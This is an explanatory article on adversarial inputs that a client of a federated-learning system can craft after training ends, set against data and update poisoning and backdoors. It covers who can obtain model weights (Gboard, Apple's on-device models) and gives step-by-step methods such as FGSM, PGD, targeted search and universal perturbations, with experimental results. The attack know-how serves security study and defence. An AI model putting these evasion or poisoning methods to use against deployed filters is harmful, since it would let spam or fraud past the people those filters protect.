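# Adversarial inputs found after federated training ends, and how they differ from poisoning the training

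## Federated learning, adversarial inputs and poisoning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own private data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared global model. The clients may be millions of phones or a few hospitals. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the name and the algorithm that most later work builds on. They were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed text that are useful for training but make sense to leave on the device because they are private and often large. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, list Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's iOS 13 among the early products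 that used federated learning.

Some clients may not be honest. A client that wants the model to make mistakes can corrupt the training, which is called poisoning. It can instead train honestly and, once the model is finished, look for an adversarial input, which is an altered input that the model gets wrong.

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the honest-training case with a hypothetical spam filter. Many users train the filter together, each on their own mail, and all end up with much the same filter. A user who wants to send a message that the filter would normally block can therefore reword it until their own copy lets it through, then send it to the others. Kim and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated federation, mostly on image classifiers, and most of the direct evidence on this subject comes from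 similar experiments.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 1,663,370 weights.

Each chosen client then trains locally. It splits its data into small batches and, for each batch b, adjusts the weights w by the rule

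w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so stepping the other way lowers it, and η sets the size of the step. The client goes through its data one or more times, then uploads its new weights but not the data.

The server finishes the round by taking a weighted average:

w(t+1) = Σₖ pₖ wₖ(t+1), with pₖ = nₖ / n

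In this formula, wₖ(t+1) is the set of weights that client k sends back, nₖ is the number of training examples it holds, and n is the total across the clients in the average. Suppose three mail users hold 100, 300 and 600 messages, so their shares pₖ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they send back values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for one weight, its new global value is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. The server broadcasts the new weights and the next round begins.

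Averaging the weights of several neural networks does not generally give a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognize digits, each on a separate sample of 600 images, and averaged their weights. The average did badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original network. Federated averaging relies on this shared starting point, which the server provides by sending its current weights to every client in the round, so the method cannot work without giving clients the model.

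### When training stops

After enough rounds, the global model's accuracy stops improving noticeably, and the model has converged. An engineer watches the training and judges when to end it, normally without proving that the neural network's weights are the best possible ones. For applications on phones, Avent and colleagues give a typical range of 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

A federated model can converge without being accurate. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, collected published results on the datasets that researchers use most. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, federated models can reach accuracies in the high nineties within a few hundred rounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the reported accuracies run from about 38% to 88%, with a median of 72%. The studies used different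 networks, training lengths and divisions of the data, so the spread reflects those differences as well as the difficulty of the photographs.

The finished model usually goes back to the clients because people use it there, as when a phone keyboard suggests words. Avent and colleagues describe the normal route: the engineer picks a good candidate, tests it, tries it on some devices while others keep the old version, and then releases it in stages. They distinguish this release from the broadcasts during training, which carry temporary versions that the user never sees at work. A client may therefore receive one or more unfinished models and later the finished one. An operator could also keep the final model on its own machines and only answer queries, which would give an attacker much less access to the model.

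### Clients whose data differ

In federated learning, a client's data seldom look like a random sample from the whole. One mail user gets mostly newsletters and another mostly invoices, and their ideas of spam may differ too. Client datasets that differ in this way are called non-IID, because they don't fit the assumption, common in statistics, that data are independent and identically distributed (IID).

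Researchers rarely have access to real clients, so they take a public dataset and divide it unevenly. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, set out a version for image classifiers. For each client they draw a mix of classes

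q ~ Dir(α p)

where p is the mix in the population as a whole and α controls how closely the clients resemble one another. As α grows very large, every client gets the same mix. As α approaches zero, each client ends up with images of a single class. Hsu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each and trained across a range of values of α.

With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, the accuracy of plain federated averaging fell to around 35% when the clients' data was most skewed, compared with 86% for a model trained on the pooled data. When the server also carried forward a running total of earlier updates, accuracy stayed above 75%.

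Another common version divides each class separately. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, five clients receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of the images of one class, and a fresh draw sets the proportions for every other class. Clients then differ in both the amount of data they hold and its mix of classes. Experiments often use α = 0.1 for strongly skewed data and α = 0.5 for moderately skewed data. At α = 100 or above, the clients are nearly identical.

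Nguyen and colleagues are wary of results from Dirichlet splits. A Dirichlet split mainly changes the proportions of the labels. It leaves out the very uneven sizes of real clients' datasets and the way clients drop in and out, so training tends to look smoother and more accurate than it would be in practice. They prefer to divide data by its real owners, as in FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters with one client per writer. The same caution applies to attack experiments on Dirichlet splits, since an attacker who trains its own model can learn only from its own share of the data.

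### Adversarial inputs and the size of a change

Take a finished model with fixed weights w, an input x and its correct label y. The attacker looks for a change d that solves

maximise L(w, x + d, y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

L is again the loss, ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the problem in this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with a general set of allowed changes in place of the budget. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed data, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The attacker uses a high loss as a convenient stand-in for a wrong answer, but x + d counts as an adversarial input only if the model misclassifies it.

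Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call an attack untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The two are the same for the spam filter, because a spam message has only one wrong label, "legitimate".

The budget means nothing until one says how to measure the change. Most work on images uses one of two measures, or norms:

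- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root.

A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels by 32 with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.03, the L∞ norm of the change is 0.03 and its L2 norm is 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66. If the attacker instead changes one number from 0 to 1, turning a black pixel bright red, both norms are 1. An L∞ budget of 0.03 therefore permits the faint change across the whole picture but not the red pixel, while an L2 budget of 1 permits the red pixel but not the faint change. Two experiments with the same budget ε can thus allow quite different attacks. The scale also matters, since some authors measure brightness from 0 to 255.

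Both norms are rough substitutes for what people notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one. The changes can be too small for anyone to see. In an extreme case, they fooled a classifier of large photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. According to Avent and colleagues, an attacker who knows the weights can frequently reduce an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy to zero on standard image benchmarks.

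Text fits this scheme less well because words are discrete. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards agency NIST, describes work from 2004 in which spam filters were among the first targets of adversarial inputs. A sender can't shift a word by 0.03, and the altered message still has to convey what the sender wants. A sensible budget might be a number of replaced words, which the search would have to stay within. Success rates for images may therefore be a poor guide to success rates for email.

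### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning changes the model itself. In data poisoning the attacker alters the examples on which a client trains, for instance by marking spam as legitimate. In update poisoning, which NIST's taxonomy calls model poisoning, the attacker alters what the client sends to the server and can ignore the prescribed training altogether. Bad data also lead to a bad update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning. Either method can aim to make the model worse across the board, or it can plant a backdoor: a behaviour that stays hidden until some pattern in the input, the trigger, activates it. In Avent and colleagues' example, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model handles most pictures correctly, but it calls a green car a bird when the mark is present. The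 trigger can also be something that occurs naturally, so that every green car becomes a bird and nobody has to touch the picture. (Avent and colleagues call backdoors "targeted" attacks, which is a different use of the word from Carlini and Wagner's.)

A mail user could do the same to the shared filter by marking many advertisements that contain an odd phrase as legitimate. If their update carries enough weight in the average, the filter may learn to let messages with that phrase through. Vassilev and colleagues describe a cruder attack on spam filters from 2008, whose designers generated spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages.

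### Before and after the end of training

Research on federated learning divides these attacks by time, following Avent and colleagues, who class poisoning as a training-time attack and adversarial inputs as an inference-time attack, or evasion. Inference means using a trained model to make predictions. A mail user who poisons the filter has to act during the training rounds, while one who only wants an adversarial message can behave perfectly until the last round and start work after receiving the finished filter. Backdoors span both stages, because the attacker plants them during training and exploits them afterwards.

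Avent and colleagues argue that a federated model differs from any other mainly in how it is trained and is used in largely the same way, so the new openings for attack lie in the training. They make an important exception for evasion. When a company trains a model in its own data centre, outsiders may only be able to send it queries. Federated training broadcasts the model, so any malicious client can mount a white-box attack, one made with full knowledge of the weights. They conclude that federated learning increases the need for defences against such attacks.

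This argument rests on the design of the system, and it seems hard to dispute that a client needs the model's weights to train them. But the argument is slightly more limited than it may appear, because a phone that joins a single round out of thousands sees only one unfinished version of the model. It gets the final weights from the later release to users, which depends more on the operator's choices than on federated averaging.

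Kim and colleagues point out that a client can compute this kind of attack on its own machine after training ends, so neither the server nor the other clients can detect it during training. If the server checked every update from the mail user, it would find only honest updates.

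## What the attacker needs from the final model and its own data

Suppose the mail user has trained honestly throughout and now wants to send a message that other people's filters will let through. The user needs some correctly labelled mail, a rough idea of what the filter does and a way to get the message to the victim, all of which are usually easy to obtain. The user also needs the finished filter or a good substitute for it. Researchers disagree about whether participants can get the filter. Some assume that every participant has a copy, while others think that the makers of real products keep it out of reach.

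### Knowing the task and reaching the victim

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI models that run on phones, describes an attacker who controls only the model's input and doesn't alter the model or the phone. This attacker may know only the type of input, the subject area and what the outputs mean. Any client of a federation knows that much because it had to prepare training examples.

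How easily the attacker can reach the victim depends on the application. Reaching a spam filter is easy because anyone can send an email. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a security study of the models built into Apple's operating systems, ranks the remote sender of texts, emails or media as the weakest attacker it considers, but also as the one that matters most for spam filtering and media analysis. In medicine, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, imagine a fraudster who manipulates a tumour detector's output so that an insurance company approves a claim.

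By this test a phone keyboard is a poor target, because its input comes from the person typing. Huang and colleagues note that users of AI on phones ordinarily control what goes into the model. An attacker who found a phrase that disrupted the word suggestions would still have to get the victim to type it. Even so, the argument about access to the weights has centred on a keyboard, Google's Gboard.

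### What the attacker can do without

The attacker does not need to send any malicious updates. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, study clients that behave well throughout training and attack afterwards. Like Kim and colleagues, they conclude that checks during training would not catch such clients.

The attacker also doesn't need many clients. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* that one attacker is enough however large the federation is, whereas in the poisoning studies they review, the attacker controls up to 10% to 25% of the clients. One is enough for an attacker who has the final weights, because a second copy adds nothing. An attacker who has to build a substitute model benefits from extra clients, since each brings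 more data.

The attacker can also ignore the server's aggregation rule, because the search for an adversarial input treats the final weights as fixed. An attacker who builds a substitute model is again a partial exception, because imitating the federated training can make the substitute match the final model more closely.

The malicious hospital that Darzi and colleagues describe needs no privileges that the other hospitals lack. It sees its own data, the network's architecture and the global weights it receives each round, but it cannot access the other hospitals' data or interfere with the aggregation or the training procedure.

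### Who holds which model

Kim and colleagues sort attackers by what they know about the victim's model. A white-box attacker has all of its weights, a grey-box attacker has a related model, and a black-box attacker has neither. The answer depends on whether the attacker took part in the training and on what kind of training it was:

| Attacker | Clients train alone | Plain federated averaging | Personalised federated learning |
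|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Black-box | White-box | Grey-box |
| Outsider | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |

Plain averaging gives every client the same weights, so a participant has the same model as the victim. In personalised federated learning, the clients train together but each ends up with its own variant. A participant's model is therefore related to the victim's and can be used as a stand-in for it. If the clients train alone, a participant has only the model it trained on its own data and is in much the same position as an outsider.

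To simulate a "black-box" attack by an outsider, Kim and colleagues trained a second model by federated averaging, starting from a different random seed. Few real outsiders could do that, since it takes something like a whole federation's data. Their outsider is therefore a strong attacker, but the term "black-box" would also apply to one with no relevant data at all.

Other researchers use the labels loosely. For example, Xiong and colleagues call their attacker black-box when describing the threat and grey-box when describing the experiments. Grey-box fits better, because the attacker has its own locally trained model and the victim runs a different one from the same federation.

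### The argument over Gboard

The white-box entry in the table assumes that a participant can read the model it helped to train. Li and colleagues accept that every participant has access to the global model in principle, but they doubt that participants can read it in practice. People take part in Gboard's training by installing an app, and the app's developer can encrypt or encapsulate the local training. To get the weights, an attacker would have to break into the app or intercept and decrypt its communication with the server, even though the app runs on the attacker's own phone. Li and colleagues think this is much harder than behaving well and keeping one's data, so they study an attacker who knows some of the training data and nothing about the model. The table would class this attacker as black-box, but it has an advantage over other black-box attackers because the victim's model learned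 from its examples.

Li and colleagues assume this and do not measure how well Gboard protects its model. *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, a later paper by Google engineers (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail, comparing Google's older training system with the one that now produces Gboard models.

In the older system, phones computed gradients themselves, which required the current weights, but most phones rarely had them. Training a Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, and 35.5 million phones were available at some point during that time. Of these, 20.5 million never received a training task, 6.5 million received at least one but never completed any, and 8.5 million contributed. For an English model, no phone could have taken part in more than eight of the first 5,000 rounds.

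In the new system, each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it to a server, where only a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. Such an environment is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. All the training happens there, so phones compute no gradients and can contribute without ever having the model. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it proposed in 2024 that depends on clients' control over their data and no longer on where the computing takes place.

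The claim that a participant may hold only its data thus fits the new Gboard training better than the training Li and colleagues had in mind, in which the weights did reach the phones. That doesn't prove the claim, because the finished models still go to phones. Google tested one of the new English models in Gboard's word correction and completion, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the trial. A user who wants the final weights now has to get them from the released app, whether or not their phone took part in the training.

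Other federations work differently. In Meta's Papaya system, as Daly and colleagues describe it, devices compute gradients and only the server uses trusted hardware, to combine them. Hospitals that train together may have no sealed app blocking their access to the model, and Darzi and colleagues assume they have none. The white-box entry seems right for hospitals running plain federated averaging on their own machines. For a phone app, it describes the most access a participant could have.

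### How often models on phones are readable

Huang and colleagues point out that developers lose control of a model once it is on a phone. An operator can avoid this by keeping the final model on its own server, but a former participant would still have its own data and anything it kept from the training.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and US app markets. Of the apps that used machine learning on the device, 41% did not protect their models. Many of the others protected them weakly, for instance by using the same encrypted model in several apps.

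More recently, Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 files of models that Apple ships with its operating systems and found unencrypted weights in 368 of them, about a third. This figure is approximate because the collection includes copies of the same model from different devices. The team also counted 281 separate weight files as readable, but 43 of these qualified only on samples in which every number was the same, which is weak evidence that they contain real weights.

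Both counts cover on-device models in general and give no specific result for Gboard. Apple has used federated learning for Siri and its keyboard, but Agyemang and colleagues do not show that any of the readable models were trained that way. Still, the counts weaken the assumption that a model inside an app or operating system must be hidden.

Even with a readable copy, the attacker has to consider which version the victim runs. Apple's SMS filters for different locales have different architectures, so a sender in one country may have the wrong filter for a recipient in another. Filters for the same locale can be identical. The Indian-English filter on the team's test device matched the copies in two other Apple system images byte for byte, and all three gave the same outputs when the researchers inserted invisible characters into messages.

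### Hiding the weights from clients

Operators can also use trusted hardware on clients' devices. Intel designed its OpenFL system to run the clients' part of the training inside such hardware. According to Daly and colleagues, this protects the model as intellectual property and lets the server check what code a client ran before accepting its update. *Pelta* (2023) proposes a similar defense against adversarial inputs, which hides part of the model in a trusted environment on the client's device. An attacker who controlled the rest of the device would then lack some of the quantities that a white-box search uses.

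According to the survey *Federated Learning* (2025), trusted hardware remains limited in availability and scale for large federations. Google has since made progress on the server side. It trained Gboard models for millions of phones on as few as 14 machines, although none of the models so far has had more than 10 million parameters. The survey's objection is stronger on the client side, where the operator has to use whatever phones and computers the clients own. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

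Google's arrangement, unlike OpenFL's or Pelta's, is meant to protect users' data from the people who run the servers. Contributors also no longer receive the model during training, but this is a side effect, and Google could not rely on it to protect the version it later releases.

### Why secure aggregation does not help

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server add up the clients' updates without seeing any single one. It does not keep the model secret.

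Take the three mail users again. Multiplied by their shares, their values for one weight were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. Call the users A, B and C, and let each pair agree on a random number that one of them adds and the other subtracts:

- A and B agree on 0.5, which A adds and B subtracts.
- A and C agree on 0.9, which A adds and C subtracts.
- B and C agree on 0.4, which B adds and C subtracts.

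A now sends 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.6, B sends 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2, and C sends 0.3 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −1.0. The server cannot tell what any client's original number was, but the random numbers cancel in the sum, so the total is still 0.8. Real protocols draw the random numbers from a far larger range and can handle clients that drop out.

The total is the new global weight, which the server needs for the next round and sends to the clients as usual. Google's older system used secure aggregation because the server could otherwise read each phone's upload. Secure aggregation protects clients from the server, but the attacker here is a client who wants the finished model, which the method is designed to compute. The mail user has no use for the other users' separate updates.

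### Former clients and old copies

A client that leaves a federation can keep its data and its model. Xiong and colleagues explicitly allow for an attacker that is a former client and knows only the task, its own data and its own model. This attacker knows its model completely, but that model may no longer be in use.

Suppose the mail user left with weights w_old, while the victims now run w_new. Let x′ be an adversarial input that the user computed on the old filter, with correct label y. Xiong and colleagues assume that the loss L can change only so fast as the weights change, which gives

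|L(w_old, x′, y) − L(w_new, x′, y)| ≤ ι ‖w_old − w_new‖

where ι is a constant. They apply this to two clients' models, but under their assumption it holds for any two sets of weights in the same network. If the filter has barely moved since the user left, a message with a high loss on the old copy must also have a high loss on the new one. That makes a wrong answer likely, though not certain. If the user left in the early rounds, the weights may have moved a long way and the inequality promises very little. It can be uninformative even for small movements, since ι may be very large for a neural network.

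Xiong and colleagues did not test former clients separately. Their experiments compare clients of the same federation, and there the attack succeeded less often the more the attacker's and victim's models differed. The same presumably holds for a former client's old copy of the model, but drift over time may change a model differently than training on different data does.

An operator can keep training or move the final model to a server, but it cannot take back the weights a former client left with. In a system like the older Gboard, those weights might be a handful of snapshots from thousands of rounds, if the user could read them at all.

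### What the attacker's own data contribute

An attacker with the final weights needs little data. The search starts from an input x and its correct label y. A mail user who wants to send a particular advertisement has both, because they have the advertisement and know it is spam. The label has to be correct because the search raises the loss on that label. If the attacker started from a legitimate message wrongly labelled as spam, a successful search would push the filter towards "legitimate", which is already the correct answer. In the hospital setting, Darzi and colleagues have the attacker train on one part of its images and start the attack from a separate part.

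An attacker without the model's weights depends much more on its data, which it uses to train a surrogate, a substitute model that it attacks in place of the victim's. The quality of the data limits the quality of the surrogate. Li and colleagues found that examples from the actual training produced better surrogates than fresh examples from the same distribution. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with a hundred different classes, was ineffective against a model trained on CIFAR-10. A participant's data therefore seem to be more useful than an outsider's. In their basic set-up, however, Li and colleagues divided the images at random among 100 clients, which gave every client a small but representative sample.

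Real clients often have a skewed share of the data. When Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients, those that trained alone reached an average accuracy of 38%, compared with 93% for federated averaging. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, the figures were 61% and 78%. An attacker whose share contains no trucks has no truck image to start from, and a surrogate trained only on that share can't learn the victim's boundary between trucks and cars. The attacker also has no good way to test its inputs, because one that fools its own skewed model may fail against the victim's.

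The result was the opposite on a set of news articles that the models had to classify as real or fake. Models that clients trained alone scored 79%, while federated averaging scored 61%. The results varied widely between clients, and Kim and colleagues scored each model on its own client's data. With only two classes, a model can score well on skewed data by favouring the more common class. A high score achieved this way would not make the model a good substitute for someone else's.

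How skewed the attacker's sample is depends on the federation. Darzi and colleagues point out that hospitals often standardize their data before training together, which makes their datasets more alike. A malicious hospital may therefore have a more representative sample of its partners' scans than a mail user has of other people's mail.

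## Searching for adversarial inputs with the final model in hand

A client that has the final weights can search for adversarial inputs with much the same software it used for training. Backpropagation, the standard routine for computing gradients in a neural network, can calculate how the loss changes with each number in the input, just as it does for each weight.

The methods below are for images and other inputs that can change by small amounts.

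### One signed step

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the gradient ∇ₓL(w, x, y) is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. An entry is positive if raising that value would raise the loss, and negative if lowering it would. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, uses only these signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

The attacker computes one gradient and takes one step, which changes every colour value with a nonzero gradient by the whole budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

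Under an L∞ limit, the best single step ignores the size of each gradient entry, because every number in the image has its own limit and changing one less doesn't allow a larger change to another. An L2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the attacker does better by making larger changes to the numbers with larger gradients. The best single step then follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

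### Why small changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It labels the picture "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if negative. A picture of a cat scores +1.0. The absolute values of the weights sum to 40, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 8/255, meaning each number can change by at most about 3% of the brightness scale.

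The attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes lowers the score by 8/255 times the size of the weight, so together they lower it by

40 × 8/255 ≈ 1.25

The new score is about −0.25, and the classifier outputs "dog". The gradient-sign method would take this same step, because the loss on a cat picture rises as the score falls. No other change within the budget lowers the score further. A budget of just over 1/40, or about 6.4/255, would have been enough to change the output.

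A random change of the same size would barely move the score. Suppose all 3,072 weights are equally large, at about 0.013 each. If an attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each number, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can push every number the right way, which here makes the change about 55 times as effective.

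The calculation ignores the limits of the brightness scale. A brightness value that is already 0 can't go lower, so the attacker gets a little less than the full shift on pictures with many pure black or white areas.

Over a short distance, the gradient gives a straight-line approximation of a neural network's loss. Darzi and colleagues follow Goodfellow in attributing adversarial inputs to this roughly linear behaviour combined with the large number of values in an input. Because neural networks are not linear, the approximation gets worse as the input moves. Halfway to the edge of the budget, some entries of the gradient may have changed sign, and a single large step would push the corresponding input values the wrong way.

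### Projected gradient descent

The usual remedy is to take many small steps and compute a new gradient before each one. Mądry and colleagues made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test of a model's robustness. Its update is

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, x(t), y))]

where α is the size of a step and Π is the projection, which brings the input back within the budget if the step has taken it outside. Despite the name, an attacker who wants any wrong answer uses the method to climb, since the aim is a higher loss. The search goes as follows:

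1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Move every number by α in the direction given by its sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, or until the model gives a wrong answer.

With an L∞ budget, the projection limits the change to each number separately. If the budget is 8/255 and the step is 2/255, a colour value that rises at every step reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 10/255 above the original, and the projection would bring it back to 8/255. With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change in proportion. A change of length 6 under a budget of 4.5 keeps its direction, but every number in it becomes three quarters as large.

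In the linear example, each step of 2/255 lowers the score by about 0.31. The model still classifies the image as a cat after three steps, when the score is 0.06, but classifies it as a dog after the fourth. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use the number of steps needed to change the model's answer as a rough measure of an input's distance from the decision boundary, the border between two answers.

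Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, explain that PGD adds a random change to the input before the search begins, while an older version, the basic iterative method, starts from the original input. Darzi and colleagues ran both on medical images with the same number of steps and found the same results or a negligible gap. A random start is still useful when a search fails, because the attacker can try again from a different starting point.

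An attacker who has the final model can also test each candidate input on their own copy, as the mail user does, and discard the failures, so they need only one success.

PGD searches within a fixed budget for the change that raises the loss most. Some other methods look for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong answer, and Dang and colleagues describe two of them. The method of Carlini and Wagner minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, with a constant that sets the balance between the two. DeepFool treats the decision boundary near the input as flat, steps just across it, and repeats if the model's answer hasn't changed. In the linear example the boundary is flat, so DeepFool would reach it in one step. If the weights are equally large, the boundary lies at an L2 distance of about 1.39 from the cat picture.

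### Choosing the wrong answer

An attacker who wants a particular label y* changes two things in the update. It computes the loss on y* instead of the correct label, and it steps downhill:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) − α · sign(∇ₓL(w, x(t), y*))]

With ten classes, a search for any error and a search for a specific wrong label can end at different inputs. A tiny change to a picture of a truck may make the model label it a car, because the model often confuses the two. That is enough for an attacker who will accept any error, but one who needs the label "bird" has to keep changing the picture and may reach the attack's limit first.

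With only two classes, as in the spam filter, the two searches take the same steps. The gradients of their losses point in opposite directions, but one search adds its gradient and the other subtracts it, so both move the input in the same direction.

### One change for many inputs

So far the attacker has searched separately for each input. It can also look for a universal perturbation, a single change d that it can add to many inputs. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022), a study of federations whose members hold different features of the same records, distinguishes these two kinds of attack. To push inputs towards the label y*, an attacker with m local examples x₁, …, xₘ would solve

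minimise (1/m) Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ + d, y*) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

PGD needs little alteration. At each step the attacker averages the gradients over its examples, or over a batch of them, and updates the shared change:

d ← Π[d − α · sign((1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(w, xᵢ + d, y*))]

Examples that already belong to class y* should be left out, since the model is supposed to give them that label anyway. It also helps to keep some examples back for testing, because a change that works on the pictures used to find it may not work on new ones.

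The change in the linear example is universal, since the best direction depends only on the weights. It lowers every cat's score by 1.25. The model now classifies cats that scored 0.4 or 1.0 as dogs, but a cat that scored 2.0 is still classified as a cat, with a score of 0.75. In a neural network, the gradient differs from picture to picture. Averaging the gradients keeps the directions that the pictures have in common and cancels many of the others, so one shared change will generally fool fewer pictures than a separate search for each would. However, the attacker only has to search once and can then apply the change to inputs it has never seen.

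The attacker's own data matter more when searching for a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many inputs, than when searching for a change to one input. A client that has only images of trucks and cars can find a change that makes the model classify them as birds, but it can't tell whether the same change would work on a ship. The experiments below all searched separately for each input, so their success rates don't apply to universal perturbations.

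### Forty clients with the same model

The experiment closest to the spam-filter story first appeared in *pFedDef* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), and the 2023 paper that supplied the story is a later version of the same work. For the main image test, the team divided CIFAR-10 among 40 clients and trained MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. To make the clients' data non-IID, they assigned each class to one of three groups and split each group among the clients using a Dirichlet draw with parameter 0.4.

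After training, one client attacked the others. It perturbed images from its own test data with ten steps of untargeted PGD against its own model, then passed them to the victims. The attack used an L2 budget of 4.5 and a step size of 0.01. The outside attacker was the strong one described earlier, which had its own federated model.

Under plain federated averaging, Kim and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

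| Dataset | Unaltered inputs | Participant's attack | Outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Fake News | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The participant's attack reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. In the 2022 version, the CIFAR-10 model started from a lower accuracy of 0.81 and also fell to 0.00. A model that sorted people into five groups by their film ratings fell from 0.51 to 0.00.

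These zeros are not very surprising, because the attacker and victim have the same weights, so an input that fools one model also fools the other. The experiment tests whether ten steps of PGD can fool an undefended network that the attacker can read, and other researchers had already shown that this is easy. It does confirm that training across 40 clients with skewed data gives the network negligible protection. Clients that trained alone or had personalised models were harder to fool.

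Having the weights made hardly any difference on CIFAR-10, where the outsider's separately trained model worked nearly as well. It mattered more on Fake News, where the victim still classified a quarter of the outsider's altered articles correctly, but none of the participant's.

Fake News is also the dataset closest to email. The zero there shows that the classifier was fragile, but not that anyone could write an article that fools it. Kim and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to turn each article into a list of numbers, which they then gave to their classifier. PGD can change those numbers by small amounts, but a sender can change only the words. There may be no article that BERT would turn into the altered numbers, and if there is one, the attacker still has to find it.

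CelebA is a somewhat more realistic test than CIFAR-10 because its data divide more naturally among clients. The team combined four yes-or-no labels (smiling, male, wearing glasses, wearing a hat) into 16 classes and shrank the photographs to 50 by 50 pixels.

### How large were the changes?

Many other studies use an L∞ budget of 8/255. Comparing it with an L2 budget of 4.5 requires a conversion that depends on one property of the inputs, so the much smaller number does not necessarily mean a smaller budget.

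If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An L2 change of 4.5 spread evenly over the image alters each number by 4.5/√3072, which is about 0.081, or nearly 21/255.

This assumes that the model receives brightness values between 0 and 1. Many programs first normalise the images by subtracting each colour's average value and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.cifar* gives the three standard deviations for CIFAR-10 as 0.247, 0.243 and 0.261. Since these are all about a quarter, a change of 1 in the normalised values is a change of about 0.25 in brightness. If the attack's budget of 4.5 applies after normalisation, the attacker can change brightness only about a quarter as much as if it applied before.

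Kim and colleagues do not state which scale they used. The documentation of their code, *pFedDef v1*, describes the budget as the size of the projection and credits the data handling to an earlier project, which doesn't settle the matter. Both possibilities therefore have to stay open:

| Budget | L2 norm in brightness units | Even change to each number |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 8/255 | up to 1.74 | 8/255 |
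| L2 of 4.5, inputs from 0 to 1 | 4.5 | about 21/255 |
| L2 of 4.5, normalised inputs | about 1.13 | about 5/255 |

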